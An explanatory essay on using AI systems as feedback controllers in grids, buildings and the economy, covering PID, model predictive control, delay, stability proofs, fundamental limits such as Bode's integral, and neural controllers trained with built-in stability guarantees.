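# Whether AI Systems Should Be Used as Feedback Controllers in Infrastructure and the Economy

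## Feedback loops and the places an AI can take in them

Feedback control means measuring a system, comparing the measurement with a target and using the difference to decide the next action. It keeps the frequency of power grids, the pressure in water mains and the temperature of buildings near chosen values, and central banks use a looser form of it to manage inflation. Most of these controllers are either short formulas with a few adjustable numbers or people following a procedure. Engineers can now also train neural networks to do the job, or use software agents built on language models. There is no single answer to whether such AI systems should run part of a society's infrastructure and economy, because steadying a turbine and setting an interest rate have little in common besides their use of feedback.

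### The parts of a loop

A heated room is an example of this structure. The room and its radiators are the plant, which is the thing being controlled. A thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat is the controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions. In other systems, a program or a person does this. The valve that the thermostat operates is the actuator, the 20 °C on the dial is the setpoint, and an open window is a disturbance. The arrangement is a feedback loop because the room's temperature determines the next action on the room.

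The heating loop also contains a delay, because radiators stay hot after the boiler stops and the room keeps warming for a while. The standard textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) notes that a good thermostat therefore turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches the setpoint.

A power grid has to hold its frequency steady, at 60 hertz in North America. All the generators in one interconnected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, compares the grid to a single large machine. If a power station drops out (the disturbance), customers draw more energy than the remaining generators supply, so the generators slow and frequency falls. Each generator has a governor, a controller that measures the local frequency and, when it drops, admits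 more steam or water to the turbine. NERC likens governors to cruise control in a car. Here too the response takes time. In one example from the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after generation was lost.

### PID, supervisory control and MPC

The simplest controller is a switch that turns the heat fully on below the setpoint and off above it. Rooms controlled this way have temperature swings of at least 1.1 °C, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026).

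A proportional controller opens the valve in proportion to the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement. This is smoother, but the room settles slightly off target because at zero error the valve would return to its resting position, which lets in too little heat on a cold day. The leftover error equals the disturbance divided by one plus the gain around the loop. In the review's simulated room that gain is 8, so a 3 °C drop outdoors leaves the room 3/9, or 0.33 °C, too cold for as long as the weather lasts. A higher gain reduces the leftover error but never removes it, and makes the loop more likely to oscillate.

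Integral action removes the offset. The controller keeps a running total of past error and goes on adjusting the valve until the total stops changing. A third term, for the error's rate of change, completes the proportional-integral-derivative or PID controller:

command = Kp × (present error) + Ki × (sum of past error) + Kd × (rate of change of error)

The three K's are gains that somebody has to tune. The second edition of *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. In buildings, technicians usually leave the derivative term off because rooms respond too slowly to need it.

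The running total of the error can cause a failure called windup. If the heating plant is off from ten at night until six in the morning but its controller stays active, the total grows for eight hours while the controller's commands have no effect. In the review's simulation, the valve was then fully open after the restart, and the room overshot its target temperature by more than 6 °C. Disabling the controller overnight, or reducing the total whenever the valve reached its limit, kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C. Similar precautions are needed whenever one controller takes over an actuator from another, including when an older controller replaces an AI that has failed.

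Grids split PID control between layers. Governors supply the proportional part. NERC gives a typical setting at which a generator would go to full output if frequency fell by 3 Hz. This stops a fall in frequency but does not return it to 60 Hz. *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* (2026) describes a slower secondary layer that then corrects the remaining deviation. This layer is usually automatic generation control, in which a control-room computer gathers readings every two to six seconds and calculates how far its area is out of balance. In NERC's worked example, an area has arranged to import 300 megawatts but actually imports 310, so it is generating 10 too little. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, and the area's share of correcting that would be to cut 5 megawatts. On balance, it should generate 5 megawatts more.

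Supervisory control chooses setpoints or modes for simpler controllers beneath it. Automatic generation control is one example, since it changes the power setpoints of generators (Dall'Anese, 2026, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*) and does not move turbine valves itself. Another is a building schedule that lowers the heating setpoint from 21 °C to about 16 °C at ten in the evening.

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a model of the building, the weather forecast and upcoming electricity prices to find the cheapest heating plan that keeps the rooms within limits. It carries out only the first step, then measures again and replans. MPC can warm a heavy building before the price rises, which no PID loop will do by itself. But someone has to build a model that predicts how each building responds, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues count this among the main practical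 obstacles.

### Why delay matters

Consider a tank whose water level is x centimetres above its setpoint. Once a minute a controller lets out a fraction g of the deviation (or adds water, if the level is low), but its measurement is d minutes old. The rule is

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d)

where k counts minutes. Say the level sat at the setpoint until a sudden inflow raised it by 10 cm at minute 0, and set g to 0.8. The deviations, in centimetres, go as follows.

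| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One minute | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Two minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

With fresh measurements, the disturbance is gone in three minutes. With a one-minute delay, the level swings back and forth, but the swings shrink. With a two-minute delay, the swings grow, and by minute 15 the level is 32 cm too low. This happens because at minute 3 the level is only 2 cm too high, but the controller is still responding to old readings of 10 cm and lets out another 8 cm in each of the next two minutes.

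A loop is stable if, after a disturbance, the system stays near its operating point or returns to it. With this rule, the loop is stable exactly when g lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.618 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten.

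Correcting more gently can compensate for delay. At g = 0.5 the two-minute loop is stable again, but it recovers slowly, with swings of 10, −7.5 and 5.6 cm that gradually die out. A loop's stability margin is how much extra gain or delay it can take before it becomes unstable. A tank with g = 0.5 and a one-minute delay would stay stable if the gain rose to anything below 1, or if the delay grew by one minute, but not by two.

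An AI can use up a feedback loop's stability margin by responding slowly. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) treats the time an AI spends on computation and calls to outside tools as a delay in the control law, and includes it in the stability analysis like any other delay. A ten-second delay lasts ten steps in a loop that acts every second, but only a sixtieth of a step in a loop that acts every ten minutes.

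### From milliseconds to months

The fastest loops on a power grid are protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment within milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. NERC describes other relays that cut off customers within fractions of a second once frequency falls to a set value. After a power station is lost, the energy in the spinning machines slows the fall in frequency over roughly the first twelve seconds. Governors start within seconds and deliver most of their response in the first minute, automatic generation control takes over from one to ten minutes, and rescheduling of power stations runs from ten minutes to hours. A governor that waited ten seconds for a language model would send its first command at about the time frequency reached its lowest point in NERC's example from the western grid.

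Buildings give a controller more time. In the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a simulated room takes 90 minutes to complete 63% of its response to a change, and the controller has several minutes to compute between actions. Monetary policy is slower still. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee schedules eight meetings a year, and a change in interest rates takes many months to affect prices.

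Slow loops can still be hard to control. A central bank's deliberation adds almost no delay, but the economy still takes a long time to respond. If the tank rule applied literally, with a meeting every six weeks and a lag of one year, d would be about eight and the largest safe gain about 0.18, though the rule should not be used as a model of an economy. A slow loop also provides far fewer decisions to learn from. Automatic generation control that acts every four seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day, and the Federal Reserve, at eight a year, would need 2,700 years to make as many.

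### Where machine learning already sits

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes. Engineers sort it into levels using the Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

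| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
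| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflow, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

CISA says predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that staff export from the plant. Nearly everything on the list is monitoring, forecasting or advice. Only the load balancing and safe-state entries at level 1 come close to a model that moves equipment. The list only gives examples, so it doesn't show how common each use is.

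### Five roles

The Purdue levels describe where software runs, but how much an AI can affect the plant depends more on what its output connects to. There are roughly five possibilities for that connection.

- Forecasting for a controller. The AI predicts demand or weather, and a conventional controller, often MPC, uses the prediction. A poor forecast can waste money or comfort, but the controller's own limits still apply.
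- Advising an operator. The AI recommends and a person decides. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person has the time and knowledge to disagree.
- Choosing setpoints. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite work by Brandi and colleagues in which a learned program set the supply-water temperature for an office heating system and ordinary loops tracked it. Engineers can confine the AI to a permitted range.
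- Acting directly on equipment. The AI replaces the PID controller and commands valves, fans or switches. Designers tend to keep something underneath. In one ventilation design from the same review, a fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. This is a simple relative of the safety filter, a verified component that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it would breach a limit.
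- Retuning or replacing the controller. The AI leaves the valve alone and changes the gains, or supplies a new control law altogether. Retuning can be slow and careful, with one change per test period and only gains from a range that keeps the loop stable.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues call retuning the least invasive way to add learning to a building, because it needs no new path to the equipment. That seems right about the wiring, but retuning seems riskier than this description suggests. In the tank with the two-minute delay, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 made a stable loop unstable. Changing the tank's setpoint could not have done that. However, an AI that keeps choosing new setpoints from fresh measurements creates a second loop around the first, with its own gain and delay, and this outer loop can oscillate too.

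Some designs fall between the roles. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026), a learned component shapes how grid frequency recovers. The controller's structure preserves stability and the economic optimum regardless of what the component has learned, as long as it stays within its permitted form.

### Three kinds of AI controller

A learned controller is usually a neural network that engineers have fitted to data or simulation. One common method is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the network by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as energy savings minus a penalty for cold rooms. If the engineers then freeze the network, it becomes a complicated but fixed formula, and they can test it as one.

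A controller that keeps learning changes its parameters while in use, so a test from March may not describe the controller in June. Such controllers predate the current wave of AI. Optimum-start programs in buildings switch the heating on as late as possible before people arrive, compare the actual warm-up time with the calculated one, and adjust their parameters for the next day.

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions through software tools, and recent agents mostly run on language models. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, which is unusual for a controller. An agent may also have permission to switch between controllers, rearrange the software around them or revise the goal. Eslami and Yu define autonomy as producing control actions without outside help under a fixed rule, and agency as the authority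 to change that rule during operation. By that definition, a thermostat is fully autonomous but has no agency, and the same is true of a frozen neural network that controls a chiller.

### The question to ask of each loop

The question "Should AI control the grid?" covers both using AI to forecast demand and replacing a governor with a neural network, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. The question has to specify the AI's role, the feedback loop, the fallback and the existing controller before evidence could settle it.

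The fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the AI fails or the plant breaches a limit. It has to act before the plant is in trouble, and the time available varies widely. In the unstable tank, the deviation passed its starting size within five minutes. A building operator may have an hour to notice a fault and switch to manual. After a large generator is lost, the fallback has only seconds to act, so it has to be automatic and already running.

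Whether an RL controller looks worthwhile can depend on what it is compared with. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe one that Silvestri and colleagues built for the heating and cooling of a real building. In simulation, it held temperature as well as an idealised MPC but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% against the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The settings differ, so the two results cannot be combined to rank all three controllers. Still, these results give owners a reason to consider RL if their building runs on fixed rules, but not if it already has a working MPC.

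## What classical control theory proves, and what no controller can do

A two-month trial in one building can't show that a control loop will stay stable in untested conditions, so engineers also rely on proofs. Some proofs guarantee that a particular controller keeps a loop stable, and others set limits on what any controller can do. Intuition is a poor substitute for proof because, as Åström and Murray point out, the parts of a loop influence each other, which makes reasoning from cause to effect circular.

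### Lyapunov's direct method

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. An engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every starting state, the system must return to the operating point.

For the water tank with fresh measurements, the square of the deviation will do. Each minute the deviation shrinks to (1 − g) times its old value, so V = x² shrinks by a factor of (1 − g)², which is below one exactly when g is between 0 and 2. With a one-minute delay and g = 0.8, x² no longer works. The level goes from −6 to −7.6 cm between minutes 3 and 4, so x² rises even though the loop is stable. A function that does work also includes the previous reading:

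V(k) = x(k)² − x(k)·x(k−1) + g·x(k−1)²

Substituting the tank rule gives V(k+1) = g·V(k). In the example, V falls from 100 to 80, 64, 51.2 and 41 while the level is still swinging. This V is positive for every g above 0.25, so a few lines of algebra prove stability for all gains between 0.25 and 1.

The method also works for nonlinear systems. If V falls only within some region, the proof covers the starting states whose V is low enough to keep the system inside that region. But the proof assumes that the equations describe the real tank. There is also no general procedure for finding V, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is stable. Researchers now sometimes train neural networks to serve as V.

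### Margins and the small-gain theorem

A stability proof for one exact model is of limited use because the real plant always differs from the model. Engineers usually express a loop's stability margin in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, which is 2 for the earlier tank with g = 0.5 and a one-minute delay. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where the gain around the loop equals one, measured in degrees of a cycle. A phase margin of 45° is an eighth of a cycle, so if the cycle lasts 80 seconds, an AI that adds ten seconds of delay uses up the whole margin.

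These two margins apply to linear loops with fixed parameters, and each is calculated for only one kind of error. If the plant's gain and lag are both slightly off, the loop can become unstable even if each error is within its margin.

The small-gain theorem also covers nonlinear systems. The theorem defines a system's gain as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs. If two stable systems form a loop and the product of their gains is below one, the loop is stable. For example, with gains of 0.8 and 0.9, each trip around the loop reduces a signal to at most 0.72 times its previous size. The original disturbance and all its returns then add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, times the original disturbance.

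The theorem does not account for timing, so some stable loops fail its test. The proportional room heater described earlier, which has a loop gain of 8, is one of them. Engineers can at least try to compute a bound on a neural network's gain. It is hard to see how they could do that for a language-model agent, because changing one word of the input may reverse the action.

### Designing for a wrong model

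Robust control applies the same idea to model error. The designer assumes that the true plant equals the model multiplied by (1 + error), where the error is stable and has a known maximum size at each frequency. The sensitivity S is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback, so |S| = 0.1 means that feedback cuts the effect tenfold. The complementary sensitivity T is the share of a measurement error that reaches the plant's output. A loop that is stable with the model itself is stable for every plant within the bound if |T| times the maximum error is below one at every frequency.

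A model that may be wrong by 50% at some frequency requires |T| below 2 there, which is easy to achieve. A model that may be wrong by 400% requires |T| below 0.25. The identity S + T = 1, which Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) lists among the limits on any design, then implies that |S| is at least 0.75, so feedback can remove no more than a quarter of the disturbance at that frequency. Doing better requires learning more about the plant, which may be a more useful job for machine learning than choosing the control law.

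### Doyle's counterexample

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is an optimal controller that uses exact measurements of every variable in the plant's state to minimise the long-run total of squared deviations plus squared control effort. In continuous time, it has guaranteed stability margins without the designer having to specify them. The loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the phase shifts by up to 60°.

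Few real plants have a sensor for every variable. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements and is itself optimal under the model. Combining the filter with a linear-quadratic regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

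Doyle's proof is a small example with two state variables. Suppose the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop is unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the disturbances relative to sensor noise. When q and σ are both 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than the model assumes, and when both are 1,000, an excess of 0.09% is enough to destabilise it. The filter uses the model's value of the actuator strength to predict the effect of each command, and an aggressive controller depends on those predictions being almost exactly right.

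The result means that optimality is no evidence of robustness, so designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller, even though not every one is fragile. Doyle notes that counterexamples with stable plants are also easy to construct.

Measuring the full state does not always make a digital controller robust either. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a discrete-time LQR whose upper gain margin is less than 2√σ, where σ is now the penalty on control effort. At σ = 0.0001, the margin is under 2%.

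### Why a high reward is not a margin

Reinforcement learning can have exactly the same objective as LQG if the reward is the negative of LQG's cost. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller this way on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. The learning program could not use the plant's equations to build the controller. It started from 30,000 random controllers and improved each over 100 steps. The best one had a cost only 8.3% above the optimum, but increasing the gain by about 1.1% made the loop unstable. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the fragility came from the objective rather than from sampling error.

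The second example was a simplified flexible aircraft, with 25 training runs. All the controllers had similar costs, between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. But the gain change each was guaranteed to withstand ranged from 1.3% to 31%, so someone who chose among them by reward alone would have had little idea how robust their controller was.

Adding more noise in training makes the margins smaller in Doyle's example, because noise enters the loop from outside, while a wrong actuator gain changes the loop itself. Randomly varying the actuator gain during training, with the maximum variation set between 10% and 40%, did increase the margins. Larger variations produced larger margins, but performance worsened. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) estimates gain and delay margins from data on real hardware and treats them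 as a goal separate from reward.

More data helps, but some plants need a great deal of it. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the extra cost that any learning method must expect when it turns a fixed set of N recorded runs into a linear controller. Once N is large enough, no method can guarantee an expected excess below

¼ · Tr(H · F⁻¹) / N

across plants close to the one in question. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller rests on slightly wrong parameters, F measures how much each run reveals about those parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. In their version of Doyle's example, where σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort, the bound grows as 1/(N·σ^1.5). Cutting σ a hundredfold therefore multiplies the data needed by a thousand. Lee and colleagues call this example contrived, though they say that similar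 sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

### Bode's integral

The results so far leave open whether a better controller could avoid these trade-offs. Work by the engineer Hendrik Bode in the 1940s shows that one of them is unavoidable. Bode's sensitivity integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency in radians per second and S(jω) is the sensitivity at that frequency. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, state the conditions. The loop must be linear, with one input and one output. It must be stable before anyone closes it as well as after, and its gain must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

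The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it elsewhere.

Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies from 0 to 1 rad/s (cycles longer than about 6.3 seconds). Over that range, ln|S| encloses an area of ln 10 × 1 = 2.303 below zero. If only the range from 1 to 5 rad/s can offset that area, ln|S| must average 2.303/4 = 0.576 there. Disturbances with cycles between about 1.3 and 6.3 seconds then grow by a geometric mean factor of e^0.576, or 1.78, so at some frequency the increase is at least 78%.

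If the plant is unstable on its own, the integral equals π times the sum of its growth rates instead of zero. For a plant whose deviations grow at 0.5 per second, the integral is 1.571. The table gives the average amplification for the same tenfold improvement below 1 rad/s.

| Range available for repayment | Stable plant | Unstable plant (growth rate 0.5 per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 rad/s | 10 times | 48 times |
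| 1 to 5 rad/s | 1.78 times | 2.63 times |
| 1 to 10 rad/s | 1.29 times | 1.54 times |
| 1 to 20 rad/s | 1.13 times | 1.23 times |

The value of Bode's sensitivity integral depends on how quickly the loop's gain falls at high frequency. If the gain falls only as 1/ω, Chen's *Principles of feedback design* gives the integral as −(π/2)·k, where k is the limit of s times the loop's transfer function as s goes to infinity. An ideal loop of this kind, such as the continuous-time LQR, can reduce disturbances at every frequency, which is why the LQR has such large stability margins on paper. Real valves and motors add further lag, which makes the gain fall faster, so any reduction at some frequencies is again fully offset by amplification at others. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster the system is with feedback than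 without it.

The constraint is stricter for plants that first respond in the wrong direction, such as a hydroelectric turbine, whose power dips briefly when the gate opens. In an example from *ME 450* (Schuster, 2025), raising the controller's gain on such a plant raises the peak amplification.

Some controllers are still better than others within these limits. The integral fixes the total area but not the frequencies at which a controller amplifies disturbances, and amplification does little harm at frequencies where disturbances are small. A learned controller might place the amplification at less harmful frequencies than a technician with a PID loop would.

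### Stein's lecture on unstable plants

In practice, a controller cannot make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an endless range of high frequencies. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989) explains that keeping even slight amplification under control requires the loop to behave precisely at those frequencies, and hardware does not. The printed version of the lecture (Stein, 2003) calls the area under the curve "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. All of the dirt has to fit within the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which engineers can predict the loop's response well. That range depends on the hardware and not on the control law.

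The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, is a practical example. Without control, its pitch deviations grew at a rate of 6 per second. Its sensors worked up to about 120 rad/s and its actuators up to about 70, but the fuselage began to bend at 40, and the flight computers were reliable only up to 30 or 40. The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 rad/s. For good control up to 3 rad/s, the smallest possible amplification under Bode's integral is e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7.

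At that level, the best phase margin was about 35°, but the military standard required 45°. Several teams used automated design methods and discovered only late in the project that no controller could meet the standard. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the plant's growth rate.

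The same reasoning gives a rough limit for slow AI agents. Stein puts the minimum for good fidelity at two to three samples per radian, so an agent that acts once every ten seconds has an available bandwidth of at most 0.05 rad/s. By the rule of thumb, it should not be the only thing stabilising a plant whose deviations double in less than about two minutes.

Actuator limits also restrict what a controller can do. Suppose a tank's deviation from its target level grows by 20% a minute and its pump can remove at most 1 cm a minute. The pump can correct a deviation of 4 cm, but above 5 cm the deviation grows faster than the pump can reduce it, and no controller can bring the level back. Stein's general point is that an unstable plant with limited actuators can only be locally stable. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached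 their maximum speed, and a redesigned version crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

Stein explains the Chernobyl accident of 1986 in these terms. The reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but on the night of the accident operators held it at 200. They had left only six to eight control rods in the core, where the rules required at least 30, and had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. When power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed, but this was too slow, even though no equipment had broken. Stein faults the designers for relying on written rules to keep the plant out of its unstable region when hardware could have enforced them.

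A controller for an unstable plant also has to keep working at all times, so engineers usually run several copies that vote. Surviving f failures by majority vote takes 2f + 1 copies. Stein describes two problems with this, and both seem worse for AI. Copies of one program share every design error, as copies of one neural network would. And if each copy keeps adapting to slightly different sensor readings, the copies drift apart until the voting logic cannot distinguish a fault from ordinary drift. The X-29 therefore carried three analog backup channels with much simpler control laws.

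### Which limits bind a learned controller

Bode's integral in the form given above, gain and phase margins, and the LQR guarantee all apply only to linear controllers that do not change over time. A neural network is generally not linear, so in principle it could avoid the limit set by the integral. Lyapunov's method and the small-gain theorem also apply to controllers that are nonlinear or change over time. So does the argument about the overwhelmed pump, because it depends only on the plant and its actuator.

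Several researchers have replaced the integral with versions based on information theory. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) traces this work to a nonlinear extension by Zang and Iglesias in 2003, and notes that the resulting bounds hold for any causal controller that stabilises the plant. A causal controller uses only past and present data, so the category includes every neural network and every language model. The bounds usually require an assumption about something other than the controller, often that the plant is linear and the disturbances are Gaussian with unchanging statistics.

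Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, dropped those assumptions too. They considered a loop in which each action takes effect at least one step later, and proved that the root-mean-square error can never be less than

2^h / √(2πe)

where h is the entropy, in bits, of the current disturbance given all earlier ones. For Gaussian disturbances, this is simply the standard deviation of the part that nobody could have predicted from the past. Say the outdoor disturbance to a room is 0.9 times its previous value plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Without control, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 2.3 °C. The best possible controller gets this down to 1 °C, and no amount of training will get it lower.

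However, the theorem assumes that the controller gets information about disturbances only through the loop. Outside information, such as a weather forecast, can reduce the error further. When a loop already performs close to this bound, a better control law would improve it by almost nothing, so AI can help mainly by forecasting disturbances.

Better sensors can also ease a limit. Seron and colleagues consider an upright pendulum on a cart, where an estimator must infer the pendulum's angle from the cart's position alone. The theory predicts that every possible estimator will amplify error at least a hundredfold at some frequency. They recommend measuring the angle directly.

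### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees start from a model, and a model with a wrong assumption can be worse than an imprecise one. Lee and colleagues describe a learner that estimates one unknown parameter correctly but assumes a value for another that is slightly wrong, by ε. The excess cost is proportional to ε²·H and does not shrink with more data. Records from a well-run plant may not reveal the mistake. In another of their examples, data gathered under nearly optimal control, with no deliberate test signals, contain no information about a parameter the controller needs.

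The proofs also assume that sensor readings are accurate apart from random noise. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two bad properties of feedback, that it can cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. Lasting sensor errors enter the same way. If a loop cuts disturbances tenfold, S + T = 1 implies |T| ≥ 0.9, so at least 90% of a slow sensor error passes into the plant. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too low, a provably stable controller with integral action will hold the room exactly 2 °C too warm. Robust control covers errors only within a bound that someone has to choose.

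The proofs also take the objective as given. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to making AI systems safe, but also says that objectives that fully capture human intent are notoriously hard to define. A heating controller can provably minimise an objective made up of energy use and cold rooms. If that objective has no term for damp, the controller may let mould grow on the walls.

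## Proofs for controllers learned from data

An engineer can put a PID controller's three gains directly into a stability proof, but a neural network can have thousands of parameters, and every round of training changes them. Engineers deal with this by restricting the network's form so that every trained version is stable, by verifying the network once training ends, or by leaving it unrestricted and placing a safety filter between it and the plant.

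### Building stability into the network

Consider a small island grid where generators, customers and a battery all connect at one point, which power engineers call a bus. A neural network decides how much power the battery absorbs or injects. The frequency follows

M·dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω)

Here ω is the deviation in hertz from nominal frequency, and u(ω) is the power in megawatts that the battery absorbs, so u is negative when the battery injects power. The imbalance p is generation minus demand, which turns negative when a generator fails. The inertia M resists changes in frequency, and the damping D is how much the imbalance shrinks on its own for each hertz of deviation. Let M be 10 megawatt-seconds per hertz and D be 1 megawatt per hertz.

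The designer imposes one condition on the network, which is that u never decreases when ω rises. Frequency can only settle at a value ω* where p = Dω* + u(ω*). There is exactly one such value, because the right-hand side always increases with ω*. Subtracting this equation from the first gives

M·dω/dt = −D(ω − ω*) − (u(ω) − u(ω*))

Now take V = ½M(ω − ω*)² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is M(ω − ω*)·dω/dt, so

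dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

Since u is increasing, the two factors in the last term never have opposite signs, so V falls at a rate of at least D(ω − ω*)². With these numbers, the distance from ω* shrinks by at least 63% every ten seconds, whatever the network has learned.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) uses this idea to train stable controllers for grid frequency. The network adds up straight-line pieces, each starting at a larger frequency deviation than the last, and keeps the total slope from turning negative, so the output never decreases as the deviation increases. Capping the output at the battery's limits preserves this condition, because the output stays constant once it reaches a limit.

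However, the proof does not show that ω* is an acceptable frequency. If the island loses 2 megawatts and the battery can inject only 0.5, frequency settles 1.5 Hz low. The loop is stable, but relays on most grids would have disconnected customers well before frequency fell that far.

### What the proof omits

The derivation assumes that the battery responds continuously. Suppose instead that a linear controller, u = kω, acts once every h seconds. In the stepwise form that Cui and colleagues use for training, with p = 0, each step multiplies the deviation by

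1 − h(D + k)/M

The loop is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so k must stay below 2M/h − D. With one action per second, the limit is 19 megawatts per hertz. A controller with k = 25 is increasing, so the continuous proof covers it, but its factor is −1.6. A deviation of 0.1 Hz becomes −0.16, then 0.26, then −0.41.

The stepwise equation, which gives a limit of 19, is an approximation. An exact calculation for a battery that holds its output constant between actions gives about 20.0. Old measurements change the limit more than this approximation does. If each reading is one second old, the limit in the stepwise model falls to 10.

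The same bound works for a neural network if the designer applies it to the steepest part of u. The bound is more restrictive when the controller acts less often. A controller that acts every hundredth of a second can have a slope of up to 1,999, which is hardly a restriction, while one that acts every five seconds must keep its slope below 3.

### From one bus to a test grid

On a larger grid, power also flows between buses, in proportion to the sine of the difference between their voltage angles. Cui and colleagues give each bus its own neural network, whose only input is the local frequency, and add terms to V for the energy associated with these angle differences. They prove stability for any positive inertia and damping and any connected layout of lines, so retraining for a different grid doesn't require a new proof.

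Their theorem covers all starting states in which the voltage angles of connected buses differ by less than 90°. That seems too broad, because a large enough difference in frequency would push the angle differences past 90°, where V may stop falling. The proof does hold when V starts too low for this to happen. It also assumes lines without losses, constant voltages and batteries that respond instantly.

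The test simulated the New England system, a standard model with 39 buses and 10 generators, with a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. Training took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Over a range of starting conditions, the learned controllers averaged about 11% lower than the best linear ones on a measure that combines the largest frequency deviation with control effort, where lower is better.

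Cui and colleagues also trained a network without the restriction. Its training loss converged too, but it produced large, unstable oscillations on the test grid. They explain that training can check only a finite number of trajectories. The restriction did not visibly worsen performance in this case, though there was no stable unrestricted network to compare with. Training the same restricted network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead took 70 minutes and gave a result about 5% worse. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, lists several uses of such networks in frequency and voltage control but reports that they are hard to train.

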